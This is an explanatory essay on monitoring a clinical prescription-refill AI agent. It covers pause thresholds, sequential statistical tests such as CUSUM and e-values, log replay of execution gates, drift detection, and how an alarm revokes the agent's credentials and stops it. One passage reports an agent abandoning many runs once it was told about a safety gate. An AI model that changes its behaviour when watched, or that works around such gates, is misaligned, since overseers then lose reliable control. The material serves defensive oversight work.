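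The two targets are weaker. A median of 15 minutes puts no limit on how long the slower half of patients wait, so the assistant could meet it while someone with chest pain waits three hours. The 90% target counts unnecessary escalations but not missed ones, so an assistant could meet it by escalating only the most obvious emergencies. Mavračić offers these figures as illustrations and doesn't derive them from clinical data. His banking example tolerates policy violations in 1% of payment attempts, and the same rate would allow the refill agent 20 violations a week.

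CHAI (2026) is stricter about emergencies. Announcing its *Best Practice Guide* for agents on 29 July 2026, it says that voice agents should escalate every clinical red flag unconditionally, and that developers should exempt those escalations from optimisation. A 90% target that included red flags would conflict with this, because the easiest way to improve the figure is to escalate fewer doubtful cases. The announcement gives no numerical condition for pausing an agent. To find safety measures, CHAI suggests asking clinicians how they would supervise a staff member doing the same task, then adding mistakes that a person almost certainly wouldn't make, such as carrying on silently when the case called for a pause.

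In its testing framework, CHAI asks organisations to calibrate numerical limits to a local baseline and revisit them as the volume and mix of cases change. The framework gives no universal cut-off, and CHAI removed several limits that lacked support. For example, the source behind proposed limits of 5% and 8% for abandoned phone calls didn't measure abandoned calls. CHAI also warns against using 60% as a target, because none of the 16 agents in a safety benchmark scored above that.

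Its remaining figures need the same caution, because CHAI's *Methodology for T&E Framework Development* says that reviewers kept sources without clinical deployment if they offered useful insight into safety or control. One version of the framework lists 32 gaps in coverage and has no measures for how agents hand over cases. Those handovers are where the refill agent would leave work that nobody is responsible for.

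### What to compare the agent with

A local baseline could be the agent's past performance, the performance of human staff or a fixed limit, and the choice affects which problems the owners can see.

The agent's past performance is the easiest baseline to obtain and the most sensitive to change, since the patients, drugs and software are mostly the same. It can't show whether that performance was acceptable, and it can miss a gradual rise in errors if the owners keep updating it. Suppose they compare each quarter with the one before and act on any rise of 25% or more. A serious-error rate that rises by 20% a quarter would never prompt them to act, even though it would go from 0.1% to 0.3% in a year and a half. The owners can avoid this by freezing the baseline at a period they have reviewed closely.

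Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Component Testing* that an agent's behaviour can shift with its memory, its updates and the workflows around it, so a frozen baseline eventually goes out of date. They classified 262 papers on validating agents, and only 14 dealt mainly with whether a system stays valid over time. There is little research on how often to replace a baseline, but a new model or a new group of patients is a good reason to do so.

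Comparing the agent with human-managed care shows whether patients would be safer without it, which is what matters most to them. The data are hard to get. If clinicians review all the agent's renewals but learn of staff errors only from complaints, the agent will look worse than it is. A fair comparison requires reviewers to check agent and staff renewals in the same way, preferably without knowing which are which.

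It also needs many cases. CHAI cites a study of emergency triage in which 89.3% of 150 AI-assisted decisions were appropriate, compared with 74.7% of 150 traditional ones. Samples of that size can detect a large difference in accuracy, but an error that happens once in 1,000 cases would probably not appear in either group. Suppose the medical group had audited 3,000 staff renewals before launch and found three serious errors. Its best estimate of the staff's serious error rate would be 0.1%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.02% to 0.29%.

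A fixed limit needs no comparison data and doesn't drift. It suits stop events, where the acceptable number is zero regardless of staff's past record. For a rate, a fixed limit can be arbitrary, set so strictly that the agent always exceeds it or so loosely that it never does.

The refill agent's owners would probably use all three. They could base the accepted rate of 0.1% on the staff audit, set a ceiling of 0.3% that no later comparison can raise, and watch for changes by comparing the agent's current work with a fixed period of its earlier work.

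### Why error budgets fit patient harm badly

Software companies use a well-tested method, the error budget, to turn a tolerated failure rate into decisions. An operations team promises that, say, 99.9% of requests will succeed over four weeks, and the other 0.1% is its error budget. While some of the budget remains, the team may release new features, even though they might cause failures. Once it has used up the budget, it stops releasing and works on reliability. Google's engineers popularised the method, which settles many arguments between people who want to release features and people who want stability, because both sides agreed to the number beforehand.

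The refill agent's accepted rate allows eight serious errors in 8,000 requests over four weeks. This resembles an error budget, but the comparison is not valid when the errors injure patients.

A failed web request usually delays someone by a few seconds until they try again. Because these failures are so alike, a web team can reasonably use what remains of its error budget on a risky update. The medical group can't justify a risky update after a quiet month on the grounds that its budget still allows six serious errors. The budget also resets every four weeks, but harm to a patient, such as a stroke, can last longer.

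A total error count also may not reveal harm concentrated in one group of patients. If all eight errors affected patients with kidney disease, who made 400 of the 8,000 requests, their serious-error rate would be 2%, even though the agent would still be within its error budget.

The budget is also slow to reveal a problem. At the unacceptable rate of six serious errors a week, three times the accepted rate, the agent would use up its four-week allowance in a little over nine days, by which time eight patients would have been at risk. Operations teams therefore watch how fast they spend the budget as well as how much is left. Clinical owners can do the same, because an agent making errors at that rate needs attention well before the allowance runs out.

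Error budgets suit problems that waste time and money, such as wrong quantities that a pharmacist corrects, needless escalations and failed tool calls. For serious errors, the accepted rate is a forecast of how often a sound agent will make them, and staff still need to investigate each one.

### When pausing does less harm than continuing

For serious errors, the owners need to know how sure they must be that the agent has deteriorated before they pause it. That depends on how much a pause would harm patients.

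Let q be the probability that the agent's serious-error rate has risen from 0.1% to 0.3%. Let L be the harm of one serious error, and d the harm of delaying one case. Assume for now that the staff who take over also make serious errors in 0.1% of cases. The expected harm for each request is then:

- If the agent keeps running: (0.001 + 0.002q) × L
- If the owners pause it: 0.001 × L + d

The 0.001 × L appears on both sides and cancels out. Pausing does less harm when 0.002qL is greater than d, or:

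**q > d ÷ ((0.003 − 0.001) × L)**

If 2,500 delayed refills do as much harm as one serious error, d is 0.0004L and the limit is 0.0004 ÷ 0.002, or 20%. A week-long pause delays 2,000 requests, which does as much harm as 0.8 serious errors. A deteriorated agent would cause four extra serious errors in that week, so a 20% chance of deterioration also means an expected 0.8 extra serious errors.

A pause is justified when the probability that the agent has deteriorated is still well below 50%. Owners who wait until they think it has probably deteriorated will wait too long, because a needless pause does much less harm than a fault that continues.

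Suppose the owners start a week believing there is a 5% chance that the agent has deteriorated. Six serious errors in a week are about 13 times as likely at the unacceptable rate as at the accepted one, so that count would raise q to about 41% and they should pause. Five would raise it to about 19%, just short of the limit. (Sequential tests can update the evidence as each case arrives, instead of waiting for the week to end.)

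Stop events follow from the same reasoning. A working agent might renew a drug against a recorded severe allergy once in a million requests, while a broken one might do it once in a thousand. Because a broken agent is 1,000 times as likely to make this error, a single case would raise even a 1% suspicion that the agent is broken to 91%.

The calculation changes a lot when delay is dangerous. jxnl.co's *Two-Stage Triage System* (2025), a practitioner's design for an agent that answers patients' messages, assigns a staffing cost but a clinical risk close to zero to each case passed to a person. That is reasonable if someone picks up the case within minutes, but if nobody does until Monday, the patient bears a risk that the design leaves out.

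In the refill service, an average value of d can hide large differences between drugs. Suppose 90% of requests are for drugs such as thyroid tablets, with a d of 0.0002L, and 10% are for drugs such as insulin that patients can't safely miss, with a d of 0.0022L. The average is still 0.0004L, but the limit for q is 10% for the routine drugs and 110% for the urgent ones. Because q can't exceed 100%, pausing the urgent refills in this example would do more harm than leaving them to the agent, even if it had certainly deteriorated.

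That is a reason to prepare a better fallback rather than keep using a broken agent. If an on-call clinician could clear urgent refills within a few hours, d for those patients might fall to 0.0003L and the limit to 15%. How far d can fall depends on each patient's recovery margin, which is how long they can safely wait. L may also differ. If a serious insulin error does three times as much harm as an average one, the original limit of 110% drops to about 37%.

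The assumption about staff matters just as much. Clinicians who suddenly take on 2,000 requests may make more mistakes than usual. If their serious-error rate rises to 0.15%, the limit for the whole service rises from 20% to 45%. d also grows as a pause continues, since a patient with a week of tablets left runs out only on the eighth day. The owners therefore need to repeat the calculation during a long pause.

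### Testing a limit on past logs

Before relying on a pause rule, the owners can test it on a year of past logs. They apply the rule to each week in order, using only the information available at the time, and note when it would have paused the agent. They then compare those dates with what clinicians later established about the agent's performance. A pause in a week when the agent was working properly is a false stop, and a deterioration that never triggers the rule is a miss. If the rule triggers late, the owners can count the patients who would have been exposed during the delay.

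Past logs give a much better estimate of false stops than of misses. Suppose the year had 50 sound weeks and two faulty ones, and the rule would have paused the agent in three sound weeks and both faulty ones. The false-stop rate is about 6% of sound weeks, or three needless pauses a year. But catching both faults is compatible with a rule that catches only 16% of faults. To estimate misses better, the owners would have to plant faults. Mavračić suggests feeding an agent synthetic inputs, such as cases with missing clinical data, in a test system that uses the same limits as the live one.

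A deeper problem with replay is that the log records what happened under the old rules. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) works out when replay can still predict the effect of a new rule, for execution gates that score how risky each action looks. If the new gate would have let everything through, the logged result still holds. If it would have stopped the run, the log shows the harm done before the stop, but the owners must supply their own value for the loss from stopping. If it would have refused one action and let the agent try again, the log can't show what the agent would have done next.

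They tested this on 7,200 logged runs of an agent working at a computer's command line in a closed test environment. Harm meant an action that broke the environment's rules. They tested two gates that refuse risky actions and let the agent retry, and decided in advance to approve a gate only if harm was at most 25% and the agent still completed at least 37% of its tasks, allowing for sampling error. When the log didn't show how a run would have ended after a refusal, they restored the saved state just before the refusal and ran the agent again from there. Finally, they ran both gates live.

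| How they estimated harm | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Log, treating every refusal as a stop | 24.5% | 10.0% |
| Log plus reruns from saved states | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |

The log alone wasn't enough to make either decision. If Zhao and colleagues had treated refusals as stops and taken the result at face value, they would have approved gate 1, which the live runs ruled out. With the reruns, they reached the same decisions as the live test, using 15% of the agent calls needed to test both gates live.

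The limit on harm that can be certified also depends on what the log records. When the log recorded harm at each step, a stopping gate could be certified to keep harm below 6.4%. When it recorded only whether harm occurred somewhere in the run, the lowest limit that could be certified was 15.9%, because the harm might have come before the stop. The refill agent's log should therefore record both that an error happened and when it took effect.

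Replay was unreliable when other conditions changed. A new model reproduced none of 99 logged runs, so a year of logs may be of little use for setting a limit once the owners install a new version. When told about the gate, the agent abandoned 181 of 400 runs, more than replay had predicted. Similarly, some clinicians may override less often if they know that their overrides count towards a pause.

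These experiments used two fairly small models in computing and airline-booking tasks, with harm rates hundreds of times higher than the refill agent's. The reruns came within 1.5 percentage points of the live results. That is a good match when the rate is 28.8%, but 1.5 points is 15 times the refill agent's entire accepted rate. The medical group can use replay to find out how often a rule would cause needless pauses. Replay can't supply d, because a log recorded while the agent was running contains no patients who waited while it was off.

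### Are the numbers too precise?

One objection is that nobody knows d or L. A limit of 20% is less precise than it looks, because it comes from someone's opinion that 2,500 late refills are as bad as one serious error. The value of q is also uncertain, because it depends on the starting suspicion. A week with five serious errors raises q to 19% if the starting suspicion is 5%, and the agent keeps running, but the same week raises q to 33% if the starting suspicion is 10%, and the owners pause the agent.

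Many cases aren't borderline, though the objection is right about those that are. If the medical group halves its estimate of d, the limit falls to 10%, and if it doubles the estimate, the limit rises to 40%. On any of these estimates, it should pause when q is 60% and carry on when q is 3%. The calculation is useful if it shows which situations are clear and which need a person's judgement. Reporting the limit as 10% to 40% is more honest than reporting it as 20%, and the owners can agree in advance to pause whenever q falls in that range if the fallback is fully staffed.

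An owner who refuses to choose a number still makes the judgement. If they let the agent run after five serious errors, they have decided that the delay from pausing it would be worse, without recording that decision where a colleague or patient could disagree. It is easier to ask people directly whether they would accept 2,500 patients waiting an extra day to prevent one serious error. Their answers will vary, and patients may answer differently from managers, so it is worth asking before an incident.

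The calculation is least reliable for hazards nobody anticipated, because it assumes the agent is in one of two conditions, each with a known error rate. A clinician who sees something alarming should be able to pause the agent whatever the value of q.

The owners may also loosen a limit when it becomes inconvenient. Mavračić's cards guard against this by treating any change to a limit as a new version that needs fresh approval. It would also be sensible to bar anyone from raising a limit while the refill agent is over it.

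## Telling a real deterioration from chance

Suppose the refill agent's owners count its serious errors every Monday and pause it if there were six or more in the past week. At the accepted rate of 0.1%, the agent makes an average of two serious errors a week, and chance alone produces six or more in 1.7% of weeks. Over a year of weekly checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 58%. If the owners paused the agent at five errors instead, that chance would be 94%.

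A stricter limit causes fewer false alarms but takes longer to catch a real fault. Several statistical methods handle this trade-off better than a weekly count. The most useful comparison between them is how many requests a faulty agent handles before each method raises the alarm.

### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

A conventional 5% test wrongly reports a change one time in 20 when nothing has changed. That figure holds only if someone runs the test once, on a number of cases chosen in advance. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how often the test wrongly reports a difference between two equally good treatments when researchers repeat it as a trial's results accumulate.

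| Number of looks at the data | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

The chance of a false alarm rises by less than 5 percentage points per look because each look reuses the data from the one before. Separate weekly counts share no data, so the chance rises faster. Testing each week's errors at the 5% level would give a 23% chance of at least one false alarm after five weeks and 40% after ten.

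Teams that monitor AI products often make the mistake of rerunning a 5% test on a rolling window each time a new result arrives. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) found that this practice raised a false alarm in 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed. In streams with a real change, 16 of the test's 60 detections came before the change.

### How clinical trials handle repeated looks

Trial organisers have good reasons to analyse results early, since patients shouldn't keep receiving the worse treatment. Pocock surveyed 40 cancer trials and found that the organisers of 33 had analysed results while the trial was still running. Of the 38 trials whose organisers answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none. He recommended a group-sequential design, in which the organisers fix the number of analyses in advance and use a stricter significance level at each one than they would for a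 single analysis. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, they need a significance level of 1.58% at each of five analyses, or 1.06% at each of ten.

With five weekly checks of the refill agent's running total of serious errors, the 1.58% level would pause the agent at 7 errors after one week, 10 after two, 13 after three, 16 after four or 18 after five. The chance of a false alarm over the five weeks would be below 5%. If the error rate had tripled to 0.3% at the start, the agent would handle an average of about 3,900 requests before the alarm.

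Another common design, by O'Brien and Fleming, sets higher thresholds at early looks than at later ones. This makes sense for a trial that might stop because a treatment seems to work, since early results fluctuate a lot. It is a poor fit for a newly updated agent, because the owners most need to catch a new fault in the first weeks, when this design makes an alarm hardest to trigger.

Trials also separate the people who judge the results from the people who run the study. The reporting guideline *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* says an independent data monitoring committee should ideally assess the accumulating data. Pocock advised some secrecy about interim results, because doctors who see an interesting difference may change their behavior. The refill agent's owners could copy both practices by having pharmacists classify errors without knowing how close the agent is to an alarm,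 and letting someone who didn't build the agent decide whether to pause it or roll it back.

A trial ends after its planned number of looks at the data, but the refill agent may run for years, so its owners need a method that doesn't require a fixed end.

### Wald's test, one request at a time

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced a test that updates the evidence after every case. It compares two possible error rates, here the accepted rate p₀ = 0.001 and the unacceptable rate p₁ = 0.003, and keeps a running score that starts at zero.

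- After a serious error, add ln(p₁ ÷ p₀) = ln 3 = 1.10.
- After a clean case, add ln((1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₀)) = −0.0020.

The score is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the results are at the unacceptable error rate than at the accepted one. A week with two errors lowers the score by 1.8, a week with four raises it by 0.4, and a week with six raises it by 2.6.

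The owners then choose two error rates for the test itself. Let α be the chance of an alarm when the agent is sound, set at 1%, and β the chance of clearing the agent when it has deteriorated, set at 10%. The test ends when the score reaches one of two lines:

- **Alarm:** ln((1 − β) ÷ α) = ln(0.9 ÷ 0.01) = 4.5
- **All clear:** ln(β ÷ (1 − α)) = ln(0.1 ÷ 0.99) = −2.3

If the score starts at zero, four errors in quick succession raise it to 4.4, just below the alarm threshold of 4.5. A fifth error triggers the alarm if all five fall within about 500 requests.

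The average time to a decision at the tripled rate follows from how fast the score climbs.

1. Average change per request: 0.003 × 1.10 − 0.997 × 0.0020 = 0.0013
2. Average score at the end: 0.9 × 4.5 + 0.1 × (−2.3) = 3.8
3. Requests needed: 3.8 ÷ 0.0013 ≈ 2,900

That is about ten days, during which the agent makes nine serious errors instead of the three expected at the accepted rate. The true average is nearer 3,200 requests, because the score usually overshoots the alarm line.

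Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer cases on average, whichever of the two hypotheses is true. Their proof doesn't cover true rates between the two. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests that the test never became popular in clinical trials partly because it could continue indefinitely if the truth lay between the two hypotheses. This is a smaller problem for the refill agent, because even at the rate where the test takes longest, about 0.18%, it would reach a decision after roughly 5,000 requests on average.

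### The cumulative-sum chart

Wald's test assumes that the agent was either sound or faulty from the first request, but an agent may work well for months and then deteriorate. If the owners kept one score running without the all-clear line, ten good weeks would lower it to about −18, and a new fault would have to reverse that whole drop before the alarm sounded.

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, fixes this by never letting the score fall below zero. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, give the rule as:

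**new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + points for this case)**

The points are the same as in Wald's test. After a good month, the refill agent's score is usually at or near zero, so a fault that starts the next day needs to raise it by no more than 4.5.

Steiner and Woodall compared the CUSUM with a popular chart of surgical deaths that has no lower limit. In one simulation, a surgeon with a 10% death rate had six deaths in a row after 93 patients. At patient 100, the CUSUM was above its alarm line in every run, while the other chart was above its line in 32% of runs.

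A CUSUM runs indefinitely, so even a sound agent will eventually set it off. The owners therefore judge it by its average run length, the average number of cases before an alarm, which they want to be long when the agent is sound and short when it is faulty. With the alarm set at 4.5, the refill agent's CUSUM would give a false alarm about once every 138,000 requests, or 69 weeks. It would detect a tripled error rate after about 3,000 requests, or ten to eleven days.

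The alarm line of 4.5 comes from the conventional error rates of 1% and 10%, and does not reflect how much harm a pause does. The owners had decided to pause once they were 20% sure of a deterioration. If they start with a 5% suspicion, they would be 83% sure by the time the score in Wald's test reaches 4.5. If they start with a 1% suspicion, they would reach their 20% limit at a score of about 3.2.

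Lowering the CUSUM's alarm threshold to 3.2 would detect the tripled rate after about 2,000 requests instead of 3,000, preventing about two more serious errors. It would also cause three false alarms a year instead of fewer than one. Each false alarm would pause the agent for a week, and the owners estimate that a week of delays does as much harm as 0.8 serious errors. The additional false alarms would therefore do as much harm as 1.8 serious errors a year, so the lower threshold is worth using if the agent develops about one real fault a year.

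### Adjusting for riskier patients

If a new kidney clinic joins the medical group, serious errors may rise because its patients take more drugs with narrow safety margins, even though the agent is no worse at its job. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, adapted the CUSUM to such changes. A statistical model first estimates each patient's expected risk, p, from characteristics such as age and illness. To detect a rise of R times in the odds of an error, the chart then adds:

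- after an error, ln(R ÷ (1 − p + Rp))
- after a clean case, ln(1 ÷ (1 − p + Rp))

With R set at 3, an error adds about 1.1 whether the patient's expected risk is 0.02% or 1%, but a clean case subtracts 0.0004 for the low-risk patient and 0.02 for the high-risk one, about 50 times as much. More errors can therefore occur before the chart signals when the agent is handling riskier requests. This could hide a weakness in the agent itself. If the risk model was trained on past renewals in which the agent often failed kidney patients, those failures would be included in the expected risk for such patients.

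English hospitals have used risk-adjusted CUSUMs nationally since 2007. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* describes how a unit at Imperial College London runs them on routine hospital data for 122 groups of diagnoses and procedures. Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018) report in *National hospital mortality surveillance system* that the charts had produced 860 alerts by October 2016. They say the system played a critical part in detecting the failures at Mid Staffordshire, an NHS trust whose poor care led to a public inquiry.

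The national regulator asked hospitals to investigate 154 of the alerts sent between 2011 and 2013. The hospitals found care they could improve in 69% of them, and in 25% they thought the failings could have affected patients. A review of patients' notes might also find something to improve at a hospital with no alert, so the 69% doesn't show how many alerts were correct. Each chart had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in a year. If all of roughly 135 hospital trusts had a chart for each of the 122 groups, chance would produce about 16 of the roughly 90 alerts sent each year.

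The larger weakness was the delay between a chart crossing its threshold and the letter to the hospital, which Cecil and colleagues found had a median of 15 weeks. In that time, the refill agent would handle 30,000 requests, ten times as many as are needed for the CUSUM to detect a tripled error rate.

### Tests that allow a look at any time

Anytime-valid tests keep their false-alarm guarantee no matter how often people check the data or when they decide to stop. Many use e-values, which *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) defines as numbers that are never negative and average at most 1 if nothing is wrong.

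The test works like a bet in which a gambler stakes £1 against the agent, at odds that are fair if its serious error rate is 0.1%. Each serious error multiplies the gambler's money by 3, and each clean case multiplies it by 0.998. If the error rate is no higher than 0.1%, the gambler can't expect to profit, and the chance of the £1 ever reaching £100 is at most 1%. The owners can therefore check the total as often as they like and raise the alarm if it reaches £100.

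*Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* points out that this is Wald's test without its all-clear line. The alarm at 100 corresponds to a score of 4.6. The refill agent would reach it after about 3,900 requests if its error rate had tripled at the start. If the fault followed ten good weeks, the alarm would take about 18,000 requests, because the gambler would have lost nearly all the money by then. Newer methods called e-detectors restart the bet to avoid this delay, but they control the average time between false alarms, as a CUSUM does, and do not provide the 1% lifetime guarantee.

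E-values are more useful when the owners can't specify the probabilities as neatly as in this example. Li used them to monitor AI models that grade the output of other AI products. A grade may fall because the product has got worse or because the grader has changed. Li had the current grader repeatedly score a fixed set of human-labelled items, so a change in those scores could come only from the grader.

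This check detected a new version of the grader in all 60 runs and never attributed the change to the product. When Li gave the grader stricter instructions, the method correctly attributed the change to the grader in 110 of 120 runs. The refill agent's owners could check their text detector in the same way but respond differently, because Li's rule attributes the change to the grader if both alarms sound close together. For a clinical agent, that could mean dismissing a real deterioration that happened at the same time.

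The same mathematics can be used to stop a single task, as in *E-valuator* (2025), a method for agents that work in steps. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains that in this method a second model scores the agent's work after each step, and a test checks whether the scores so far look more like those of failed runs than successful ones. Setting the alarm threshold from past runs instead can catch more failures but gives a weaker guarantee.

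Results on real data have been less reassuring. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) tried these methods on live streams of forecasts, and e-detectors raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold. The mathematical guarantee depends on assumptions about normal data that often don't hold for real data. For instance, the refill agent's errors may not be independent. One faulty import of pharmacy records could cause five errors in an hour, which the test would count as five separate pieces of evidence.

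In that study, the harm came from the action that the alarms triggered. The paper recommends reporting how often a test raises an alarm on clean data. The refill agent's owners could measure this by replaying their logs.

### How many requests each method lets through

The table below compares the methods when the refill agent's serious-error rate jumps to 0.3%. It assumes that the fault starts at the beginning of a counting period, that errors are independent, and that staff check every request and recognise serious errors immediately. Each request counts as one patient exposed to the faulty agent.

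| Method | False alarms if the agent is sound | Requests before the alarm | Serious errors by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every four weeks, pause at 13 | Every 63 weeks | 8,000 | 24 |
| Count every week, pause at 6 | Every 60 weeks | 3,600 | 11 |
| Five weekly looks at Pocock's level | Below 5% over five weeks | 3,900 | 12 |
| Wald's test | 1% per test | 2,900 to 3,200 | 9 |
| CUSUM, alarm at 4.5 | Every 69 weeks | 3,000 | 9 |
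| CUSUM, alarm at 3.2 | Every 17 weeks | 2,000 | 6 |
| E-value test, starting with the fault | At most 1%, ever | 3,900 | 12 |
| E-value test, after ten good weeks | At most 1%, ever | 18,000 | 53 |

A CUSUM is probably the best choice for the refill agent because it can run indefinitely and a long good period doesn't delay its alarm when performance later worsens. But it improves only modestly on a weekly count, by about 600 requests and two serious errors. Moving from a four-week count to a weekly one prevents far more harm than refining the statistics.

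### When errors come to light late

Each day between an error and its discovery adds about 286 requests to these figures. If staff take a week to recognise serious errors, the CUSUM's figure rises from 3,000 requests to 5,000. The owners should treat unreviewed requests as unknown, because counting them as clean would lower the score by 4 for every 2,000 requests and could hide a fault.

Reviewing only a sample of requests makes detection much slower. If pharmacists review one request in five at random, the CUSUM still needs about 3,000 reviewed requests, but the agent handles 15,000 in the meantime and makes 45 serious errors. This is a strong reason to review every request for the first few weeks after an update.

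Staff may also change their minds about an error. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* (Silva and Maro, 2026) describes this problem in vaccine monitoring, where later records can move an adverse event to a different period or remove it. In one example, four events all fall in the period soon after vaccination, which would happen by chance only 1.2% of the time. If one of them turns out to belong to a later period, the remaining evidence would arise by chance 11% of the time, and the alarm was unjustified.

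The refill agent's CUSUM is just as sensitive. Five errors in quick succession take it past 4.5, but if a pharmacist downgrades one of them to minor, the score falls back to about 4.4. Silva and Maro propose deciding in advance how many events might change and raising the threshold to allow for them. Allowing for one changed error would delay detection by roughly 800 requests. The medical group may prefer to pause at once and accept that it will sometimes restart the agent a day later.

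Changes in record-keeping can look like changes in safety. When US vaccine researchers tested their monitoring system on two whooping-cough vaccines, the older one appeared to cause fewer seizures than the newer one, although earlier studies had led them to expect more. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* attributes this to strong trends in recorded seizures, most likely caused by better data collection.

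One safeguard is to include comparisons that should show no effect. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes how a variant of Wald's test performed on the records of about eight million insured people. The test detected the known harms of four out of five drugs and raised no alarm for two drugs chosen because they shouldn't cause those harms. The refill agent's owners could chart errors in prescriptions that the agent never touches. If those errors rise too, the cause is probably in the records or the pharmacy.

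### Rare harms, slow drift and several signals

Rare harms take much longer to detect. Suppose the refill agent causes one death per 100,000 requests, or about one a year. If that rate tripled, Wald's test would need 295,000 requests, or almost three years, to detect it. The test needs about nine events at the tripled rate, however rare they are. Since nobody should wait for nine deaths, the owners have to treat one such death as a stop event or monitor something more common that tends to precede it. If near misses normally occur in 1% of requests, the test would detect a tripling after about 290 requests, or one day. This only helps if near misses rise along with deaths.

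The size of the deterioration matters as much as its frequency.

| New serious-error rate | Requests before the CUSUM alarm at 4.5 | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 250 | Less than a day |
| 0.3% | 3,000 | 10 to 11 days |
| 0.15% | 22,000 | 11 weeks |

A sudden, severe fault is easy to detect, but slow drift is harder because the CUSUM's score doesn't rise on average until the error rate passes about 0.18%. The owners could run a second chart tuned to smaller increases, but it would also need many requests to detect them. Both charts should keep the same frozen baseline.

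Most owners will watch several signals at once, and each adds false alarms. Nine separate tests, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, could have a combined rate of up to 9%. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 1% among the nine tests. For the refill agent, this would raise the alarm line in Wald's test from 4.5 to 6.7 and the number of requests needed from 2,900 to about 4,500.

Averaging e-values across signals is a better option. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) notes that the average of several e-values is also a valid e-value, even if the signals are related. With nine signals, the average reaches 100 if all nine reach 100, or if one alone reaches 900, which is the threshold the Bonferroni correction would set for each signal. Averaging therefore detects any deterioration that the Bonferroni correction would, and can also detect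 one in which several signals worsen together but none reaches 900.

Combining all patients into one chart can also hide a deterioration that affects only some of them. In Li's experiments, a test on all the data never detected a mild deterioration that affected only one topic, while separate tests for each topic did. A single CUSUM would likewise miss the earlier case in which all the refill agent's serious errors affected kidney patients, whose error rate was 2%. A separate chart for those patients, who make 100 requests a week, would raise the alarm after about 250 of their requests, or two and a half weeks.

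### Watching the data before the errors are known

Owners who can't wait for confirmed errors can look for changes in the data that the agent receives. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tested this approach on the records of 143,049 inpatients at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020. They built a model to predict whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks, then simulated its use over time. The model only made predictions, but a clinical agent depends on the same kinds of data.

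Their monitor used a statistical test to compare the model's predictions for recent patients with its predictions for earlier ones. It didn't require data on which patients had died. For monitoring over time, it used a 14-day window that moved forward one day at a time, and the best settings included 1,000 hospital stays in each test.

Some changes that sounded important caused no detectable shift, such as when two hospitals replaced a blood test for heart damage with a more sensitive version. At another hospital, the monitor did detect shifts when doctors changed how often they ordered two other blood tests, one for heart failure and one for blood clots. Subasri and colleagues found no shift when they compared all pandemic patients with earlier ones, but the moving window detected one in April 2020, during the first wave.

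The shifts reduced accuracy most in particular groups of patients. Subasri and colleagues measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a patient who died above one who survived, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. After the change in heart-failure testing, AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with nervous-system diseases and by 0.12 for respiratory patients.

During the pandemic, retraining the model whenever the monitor found a shift worked better than leaving it unchanged. Subasri and colleagues report an AUROC gain of 0.44, which seems implausibly large. AUROC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have had to average 0.56 or less, but the original model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the disease groups they reported.

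The monitor also had the problem of repeated testing. It ran daily for 18 months and performed best with a 1% threshold. At that threshold, chance alone would cause false alarms on five or six days.

The refill agent handles 1,000 requests in three and a half days, so this kind of monitor could raise an alert before a CUSUM had enough confirmed errors to do so. Because the change might be harmless, the alert should lead to more review instead of a pause. If pharmacists normally check one request in five, checking all of them after an alert would cut the time a CUSUM needs to detect a tripled error rate from seven and a half weeks to about ten days.

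## How a crossed threshold stops or restricts the agent

The CUSUM alarm protects patients only if it changes what the refill agent can do. Suppose a pharmacist classifies one of the agent's renewals as a serious error at 5:40 pm on a Friday, and the CUSUM score rises from 3.6 to 4.7, past the alarm line of 4.5. If the alarm only sends an email and nobody reads it until 8 am on Monday, the agent will keep sending renewals all weekend.

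### From the alarm to the effect

For the refill agent, the sequence could run as follows.

1. Monitor: a program separate from the agent records the pharmacist's classification and updates the score.
2. Decision rule: the program looks up the response that the owners agreed for this signal, which is to pause the whole agent. It issues a stop order with a time, a reason and a scope.
3. Execution gate: the gate checks for stop orders before each action, so it now blocks every new renewal.
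4. Credentials: the medical group's login system revokes the agent's access to patient records and every other system it can reach.
5. Queue: the software freezes the requests that the agent hasn't finished and moves them to a staff worklist, with the patients who will run out soonest at the top.
6. Notice: the on-call clinician gets a phone call and has ten minutes to acknowledge it before the software calls the next person on the list.

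The phone call comes last because the gate doesn't need to wait for an answer. A person who acknowledges the call has only begun to take over.

The gate enforces most stops and restrictions. Before it lets a renewal through, it checks that no stop order applies, that the agent has permission for that drug and dose, that a clinician has confirmed the renewal if the rules require it, and that the same renewal hasn't already gone out. Fixed code should perform these checks instead of relying on a language model's judgement. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* gives the example of a rule that forbids prescribing potassium to a patient whose blood potassium is above 5.5 milliequivalents per litre, whatever the agent's model outputs.

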